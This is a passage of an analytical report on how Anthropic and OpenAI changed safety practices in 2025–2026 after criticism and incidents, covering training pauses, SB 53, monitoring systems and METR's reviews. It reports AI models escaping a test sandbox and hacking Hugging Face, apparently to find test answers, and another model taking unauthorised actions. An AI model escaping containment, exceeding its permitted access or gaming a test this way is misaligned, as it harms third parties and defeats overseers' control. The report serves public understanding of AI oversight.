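| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model to improve future ones | Take a first step towards a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI | An experiment, which Anthropic may lengthen |

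Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

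Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep finding improvements in the meantime. These judgments are compatible, since Amodei was considering how much the delay would hurt Anthropic's competitive position and Lifland was considering how much it would benefit everyone else.

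In Lifland's model, the 14-day wait had a larger effect. If Anthropic maintained it as AI took over more AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are speculative and highly uncertain, but the ranking makes sense because a waiting period slows the feedback from each AI model to the next.

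*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was much harsher. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

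### Criticism, events or strategy

Criticism of Anthropic peaked just before the announcement. On 5 November, ABC News reported a group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Later that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, and the 14-day wait is a very weak version of that.

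Earlier that year, Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

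Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also ruled out a credible concern about one as the cause. However, a few weeks earlier Anthropic had said that its models met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, which may have contributed to the delay. In 2025 it had expected to require stronger security for a model at that level. Delaying a training run to protect the weights is roughly what Anthropic's old if-then rules would have required, though it no longer promised to follow them.

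The decision also fits a strategy that Anthropic had been describing for months. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer. The day before the November announcement, CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argued that the company's real plan was to race to build the most capable AI it could control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 considered this a bad plan and expected the lead to be less than a month.

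Faster progress and the summer's incidents probably explain most of the decision to slow down. Anthropic had been moving staff to safety work for months, so it probably did not improvise the whole package in response to a protest. Criticism more plausibly affected what Anthropic announced and when, particularly the 14-day wait, which addresses the critics' main fear and puts little burden on the company. By the definitions used here, the pause is a partial change. It is unacknowledged because Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for it.

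Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after news of its six-week pause, although there were also rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors would force a listed company to keep developing AI without pausing. A six-week pause is also much easier to sustain than the open-ended one that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

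## OpenAI after a watchdog's complaint and after its models hacked Hugging Face

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI denied it and did not change its practice. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. By mid-August OpenAI had paused some of its training and introduced safeguards similar to those the watchdog had said were missing. Because both cases involve the same framework and much the same risk, the effects of criticism and of an accident can be compared unusually closely.

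### What SB 53 requires

The watchdog's complaint relied on SB 53, the California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model, and report regularly to California's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using their models internally.

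The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

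SB 53 leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company, but the company must then follow what it published and may not make misleading statements about its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI raises tens of billions of dollars, so a finding that it broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

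### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but treated it as High because it could not rule out that it was. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one of them, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

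OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to secure the weights of a model with that rating and to protect the model against misuse before releasing it. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for any "large-scale internal deployment", which are meant to stop the model from causing severe harm on its own initiative while OpenAI's staff are using it. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

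The system card supports much of that charge. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the system checked a model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that it therefore could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient.

In the same passage, OpenAI explains why it thought it didn't need one. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions. OpenAI published this note with the model, so it was not a concession to The Midas Project, and the note may have helped the group find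 the problem.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Its spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's own experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, responded that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing", since SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they choose themselves and be honest about it.

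### Testing the two readings

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risks of High hacking ability, not in the neighbouring column that lists the required safeguards. One of those risks is that a model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading is still possible. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, and the misalignment safeguards seem to correspond to the risk that mentions autonomy. In the framework, OpenAI also calls its safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to first work out how a harm could plausibly occur. If a model can't act alone for long, staff might reasonably conclude that this harm couldn't plausibly occur.

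An appendix to the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists several ways for the company to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and the first is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. There would be little reason to list this as a way to meet the requirement if a lack of autonomy exempted the model from it altogether.

A passage on long-range autonomy elsewhere in the framework fits either reading. Under this passage, OpenAI should require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any of the main risk categories. Taken literally, this applies to every High model, including those OpenAI had already rated High for biology. But the instruction appears as a response to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may have meant it only for models with that ability.

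On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better. Even under OpenAI's reading, the company would still need good grounds for believing that the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests for this. It assumed that the model lacked autonomy despite being unsure, whereas it assumed the worst when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability.

The available evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. The system card describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model continue to make progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying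 out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, although it also found the model very good at sabotaging AI research when told to. OpenAI may have been right that the model was not dangerous in this way, but it had not shown this to the standard its framework describes.

### After the complaint

California's attorney general could have used this case to test the new law. His office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action seems to have become public since.

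OpenAI does not appear to have rewritten the clause either, since the current version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be the one from April 2025. Instead, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It describes itself as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and also covers the company's obligations under the EU's code of practice. It has no equivalent of the disputed clause. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. The framework says that OpenAI will reduce these models' risks to acceptable levels, but it lists no specific safeguards against misalignment that a High hacking rating would trigger.

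OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But the new document may have the same legal effect as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. If OpenAI broke the disputed clause today, it could argue that it had not broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. A prosecutor might respond by citing the new document's statement that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", but that statement is a weaker basis for a case than the clause itself.

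OpenAI had reason to write such a document even without the complaint, since European rules also call for a public summary. The complaint may have made the company more careful about which promises to include. Either way, OpenAI did not do what The Midas Project wanted, so its response counts as a dispute.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally prevent such use and ran the models in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack within the test, but not to leave it or attack another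 company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI only connected the intrusion to its own test days later, and then disclosed that its models were responsible. The day before that disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from isolation in a separate incident. Calvin called the Hugging Face intrusion the first very big example of a highly capable model breaking out in a way that harmed a third party.

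SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that developers must report incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. O'Melveny adds that developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but the exclusion for tests presumably applies there too. Reports under the law go to the state's emergency office, not to the public. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore voluntary, though staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the FBI.

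The intrusion also made The Midas Project's complaint look more serious. The missing safeguards were meant for powerful models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. The framework's examples include strong isolation and monitors that catch harmful actions, and OpenAI's isolation and monitoring both failed in July. Complying in February might not have prevented the intrusion, because the clause covers large-scale internal use and might not have applied to a test. But to comply, OpenAI would probably have had to build faster monitoring several months sooner, which it could then have used in its tests.

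### The attorneys general's demands

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman. California's attorney general, the only one who can enforce SB 53, was not among them. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), said that OpenAI might have violated other laws, including state rules on consumer protection and data privacy. It also cited press reports of earlier warning signs, such as tests in which the monitoring systems had been disconnected. The attorneys general said they intended to take "decisive action" and made three demands.

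| Demand | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve all records about the intrusion, similar incidents and any concerns raised about testing | No public reply is known | No known action |
| Make sure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing | No new promise is known, but its policy since 2024 has ruled out punishing reports made in good faith | No known action |
| Stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until OpenAI can show that it controls them | Paused many runs after the intrusion and restarted them as they met new security rules, but continued to test hacking ability | Partial change |

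The lack of a public reply to the first demand means little, because companies that expect a lawsuit normally have to keep relevant records anyway and rarely announce that they are doing so.

The third demand was the most important, and OpenAI did not fully comply. On 7 August, four days after the letter, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests "over the past few days" had shown large advances in hacking by an upcoming model called Astra. The company was still measuring its models' hacking ability in the week that the attorneys general told it to stop at least some such tests. It is unclear whether the Astra tests were exactly the kind they meant.

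OpenAI had a good reason to continue testing its models' hacking ability. The tests showed that Astra might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Without such tests, a company might not learn that a model needed its strictest safeguards. The attorneys general partly allowed for this, since they would accept tests that OpenAI could show were under control.

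### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI's first pause came before the letter. Immediately after the intrusion, it stopped running its frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. On 7 August it also paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, though it said Astra had not taken part in the intrusion.

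OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller experiments. OpenAI gave no date for restarting that run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

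OpenAI also now requires stronger isolation for any work that executes code written by a model, and it designed its networks so that a single breach should not give a model access to the internet. It had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, and it acknowledged that this missed some runs in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

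The system first scans a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In February, OpenAI could only review a model's actions after the fact. The current system is much closer to what the framework's clause on misalignment seemed to require then.

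OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It kept these measures after attention faded. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, and it acknowledged that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). That month it also began letting outside assessors into the company.

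OpenAI took longer to rewrite its framework, which it said in August it would "evolve" to cover all of training as well as deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

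OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company expects to update it before any model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI gave Astra that rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, apparently without having published an update. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had announced new safeguards in August and paused the Astra work that fell short of them, which arguably satisfied the rule. But the framework contained no standard for Critical models that outsiders could use to check this.

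### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that no other major AI lab had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

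None of the fifteen attorneys general had asked for what OpenAI proposed. The closest request came from Hugging Face's chief executive, who on 3 August called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI's proposal addressed the same gap, but as The Next Web describes it, it emphasized monitoring models rather than telling the public what the models had done.

Calvin welcomed the proposal because many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now presented itself as a supporter of SB 53. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". Less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws.

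The proposal may also have come too late for that year, since California's legislature was in the last days of its session. It would have cost OpenAI little, because the company had adopted such monitoring three days earlier. A law would mainly have imposed the same expense on competitors. But OpenAI kept calling for binding rules after the session. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the company's own investigations of the intrusion as evidence that the whole industry needed stronger standards.

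### Caution as a selling point

Some critics thought OpenAI was also profiting from its caution. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider wrote that the company could claim its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI's own statements gave this view some support. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, warned of "persistent" attacks from openly available models and said people would need "really superior models", which OpenAI sells, to fend them off.

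A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit took the breakouts more seriously and described them as a wake-up call to make training environments safer. But the employee also thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. If so, OpenAI's example could have only a limited effect, even if the company's motives were good.

OpenAI probably did not act mainly for good publicity. It gave up training time on its most important models and took on a large continuing expense, and it could have advertised Astra's abilities without doing either.

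### What the incident changed and what the critics changed

The intrusion explains the August measures better than the attorneys general's letter does. OpenAI began its pauses before the letter arrived, and its new rules fixed the isolation and monitoring that had failed. It cited the intrusion and Astra's test results as its reasons and did not mention the letter. Astra was a separate cause, because the framework already called for stronger safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI should therefore have slowed some of its work on Astra even if no model had escaped.

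The letter may have influenced what OpenAI did next. Fifteen states had threatened to act and wanted proof that the company could control its tests, and OpenAI's detailed account of 18 August provided some. But OpenAI also had to reassure Hugging Face and its own customers, so it might have published a similar account without the letter. Criticism more likely contributed to OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. Journalists had exposed the gap in the law in July, Hugging Face had asked for a remedy, and OpenAI proposed one less than three weeks later.

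The February complaint suggests that a developer may refuse even a specific request if meeting it is expensive. The Midas Project asked OpenAI to put in place the safeguards named in one clause of OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI refused, and its later estimate of the cost of monitoring suggests that expense was a reason. The complaint could have led to a penalty only if California had enforced the law, and there was no public sign that it would. In August OpenAI accepted much of that expense because its models had already attacked another company and it was about to have a more dangerous model. The Midas Project had identified a real weakness five months before the intrusion, but OpenAI has not credited it with any of the changes.

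## Outside experts review OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI has been more receptive to criticism it asked for. In the summer of 2025, about half a year before The Midas Project's complaint, it invited outside experts to find weaknesses in its safety tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models it planned to give away, and it adopted half of their recommendations. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, both published accounts of the recommendations and the company's response.

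### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after postponing them in July over security concerns. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, they were OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer.

When a model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once the weights are public. An attacker can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) so that it stops refusing harmful requests or learns harmful skills. Testing only the released version would therefore reveal little about what a fine-tuned version could do.

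OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before anyone else could, a process Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

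OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would be rated "High" under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. A High rating would probably have stopped the release, because users can remove the required safeguards from an open-weight model.

### A narrow review

OpenAI chose a methodology review, in which outside experts check how a company ran its tests but don't run any themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such large experiments. The reviewers were METR; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws.

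The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model that had been fine-tuned in the same way. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. This let them criticise the method while OpenAI could still change its experiments on gpt-oss.

METR describes the review's scope as "intentionally narrow". A recommendation had to help draw out dangerous capabilities or add tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could do in 14 business days with data it could obtain. The deadline would have ruled out, for example, a long trial of how much the model helped novices in a real laboratory. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered ways to reduce the risk.

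### How much OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. After reading the published paper, METR counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Extra tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None marked urgent | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
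| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as implemented. The extra one is probably a request for clear criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partially addressed.

OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. With less than three weeks to make changes, it presumably started with what the reviewers thought most important. It was also more willing to push the model harder on existing tests than to add new ones, which usually take longer to prepare.

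OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. Subtracting METR's figures from these totals would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, which is impossible. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers' lists overlapped and that another reviewer marked as urgent an item that METR had not.

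The "implemented" items also required very different amounts of work. Two of METR's urgent items mostly required OpenAI to report more clearly, by stating its assumptions about attackers and separating refusals from wrong answers. For a third, METR asked for graphs showing whether scores rise when the model gets more computing time per question. METR counted this item as done but credited OpenAI with graphs for only one test, although the published paper has similar graphs for hacking challenges too. For the remaining two, OpenAI changed the biology experiments themselves.

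### The corrected biology test

Both of those items concerned ProtocolQA, a test of how well a model can correct laboratory procedures. Each of the 108 questions OpenAI used presents a common procedure with a serious error in it, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of the company's biology tests except ProtocolQA. A fault in this test could therefore have changed how dangerous the models appeared.

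METR asked for more checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version of the test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also confirmed that gpt-oss never refused the questions, and retested o3 with certain websites blocked so that it could not look up the answers.

It then added a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and no model reached their 80th percentile score of 36.4%.

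METR also asked OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. After this training, the model still performed worse than the experts.

Correcting the test made the models look safer by lowering their scores, which helped the case for release. The new training data, however, could have raised gpt-oss's score and put the release at risk. OpenAI made both changes, which suggests that it was not just picking the advice that suited it.

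These count as acknowledged changes because OpenAI credits the reviewers' recommendations in the model card, but it might have made some of them anyway. Wallace and colleagues write that they built the new training data because their initial experiments had shown that the model was weakest, compared with experts, at finding errors. TroubleshootingBench also required scientists to write, check and answer the questions, which would be hard to fit into 14 business days, so OpenAI may have begun work on it before the review.

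The review does not appear to have changed OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, and the fine-tuned biology model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. The model fine-tuned for hacking completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The review mainly gave readers more reason to trust these results.

### The unpublished criteria for "High"

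OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for a High rating, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. In response to METR's request, it said it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. It did explain that it used ProtocolQA because the test measures skill in detecting errors, which its other tests could not measure.

METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had set before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

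The two answers are compatible, because the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to combine test results with broader judgment. But outsiders cannot check the rating from these answers. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, for example, every model beat the 63% scored by the expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that the experts would have scored as a group if their most common answer to each question had been used. Without the criteria, a reader cannot tell which of these comparisons matters, or how many tests a model must pass before OpenAI rates it High.

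OpenAI also lists clarifying its expert baselines as a change it made, but this claim has a similar problem. The model card describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile of individual experts.

This refusal doesn't fit the idea that companies grant requests that are specific and take little work. METR's request was specific, and OpenAI could apparently have met it by publishing thresholds it already had. But publishing them would have limited OpenAI's freedom to decide later that a model was safe to release. OpenAI might also have had to explain any change to the thresholds when it introduced new tests. As a compromise on changing thresholds, METR suggested that OpenAI update them regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing a model.

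### What the other reviewers asked for

OpenAI does not identify who made each recommendation. The model card's appendix includes some changes not among METR's urgent items, such as using an updated virology test and checking the fine-tuning settings. It also explains why OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The rejected recommendations probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR thought OpenAI had at least partially addressed all of METR's urgent items.

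| Rejected recommendation | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| On every test, let the model make several attempts and select the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating all the tests |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to set risk thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test measured something the others did not, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
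| Estimate how much gpt-oss would help attackers with tasks that closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in the tests, so the comparison would reveal little |

Some evidence supports the reason for rejecting repeated attempts. In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues found that having the model choose among several possible next steps improved scores only slightly. But they acknowledged that better software around the model and other ways of selecting answers might raise its performance.

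OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping ProtocolQA, but it also benefited from doing so. ProtocolQA was the only original biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, and without it OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High.

The other eight rejected recommendations remain unpublished. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for rejecting recommendations, but METR's post describes only the urgent recommendations, so outsiders can't judge whether most of the rejections were sensible.

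### What METR could judge and publish

METR had no say in whether OpenAI should release the weights, and did not assess the model's overall capabilities. OpenAI asked it to check whether the justifications for the risk thresholds were clear, not whether they were correct. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the improved weights for others to build on.

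METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI asked METR to delete a passage about the High criteria that compared the published paper with the earlier draft, because it considered the draft confidential. METR did so and says that its conclusions did not change. But the deletion concerned the main point of disagreement, and readers can't tell whether the draft said more about the criteria than the published paper does.

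OpenAI approved a post that criticises it for keeping the criteria secret, so it was not using its veto to block all criticism. But the veto is broad. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their research, and treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

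### When a methodology review makes sense

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes the general case for methodology reviews, which examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of biological knowledge might show that a model understands microbiology without showing whether it could help someone make a weapon. Reviewers can spot such problems without repeating expensive experiments, and their advice is most useful early, when the company can still act on it. The gpt-oss review didn't require repeating such experiments, and it took place early enough for OpenAI to act on the advice.

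The main drawback of reviewing a test without running it is that reviewers cannot see mistakes that appear only when someone runs it. Replicating the test can catch these mistakes, but it takes more time and computing power, and needs a nearly identical model and detailed instructions. Reviewers can also ask the company to look for mistakes itself, as METR did with ProtocolQA, but then they have to trust what it reports.

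OpenAI's argument about infrastructure explains why it did not ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning, but it is a weaker reason not to let them test the resulting models. In biology, OpenAI did let SecureBio test a maliciously fine-tuned version, separately from the methodology review. Wallace and colleagues report that it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI reports no comparable outside test of the version fine-tuned for hacking.

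Even when a test is sound, the company still has to decide what the result means. The Frontier Model Forum describes a separate "holistic review" that examines the reasoning from the evidence to a safety conclusion. METR's review of gpt-oss did not cover that reasoning.

### Whether OpenAI repeated the exercise

OpenAI did not repeat the review for its next open-weight release, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. These models label content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI argued in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied, because it had built the new models from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. That is a fair reason not to start again, but reusing the estimates also carried over any weaknesses in the original tests.

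The following month, OpenAI said it hoped to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests. No later OpenAI release is publicly known to have had a similar review, with a published count of what the company accepted and rejected. The company has since released OpenAI Privacy Filter, a small, specialised open-weight model for masking personal data, but it does not appear to have released a more powerful general-purpose open-weight model that would raise the same question.

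OpenAI has continued to work with METR. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published. Five months later, the company announced that embedded evaluators could publish independently, subject to redactions and delays.

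## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. A month later OpenAI agreed to let in four outside groups on tighter terms. Evaluators had long wanted such access. METR's *Updates*, an index of its publications, lists a January 2025 article arguing that testing models just before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Both companies promised the access in the same week of September 2026, during an outcry over a researcher's resignation. By then, Anthropic had been showing METR unpublished evidence for a year.

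### METR reads Anthropic's unredacted report

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The report defined this as the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose, and concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible.

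METR received the full text, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, along with a critique by another Anthropic team. It could question staff in a shared Slack channel. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that METR knew about every unusual ability the model had. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one by the time it published.

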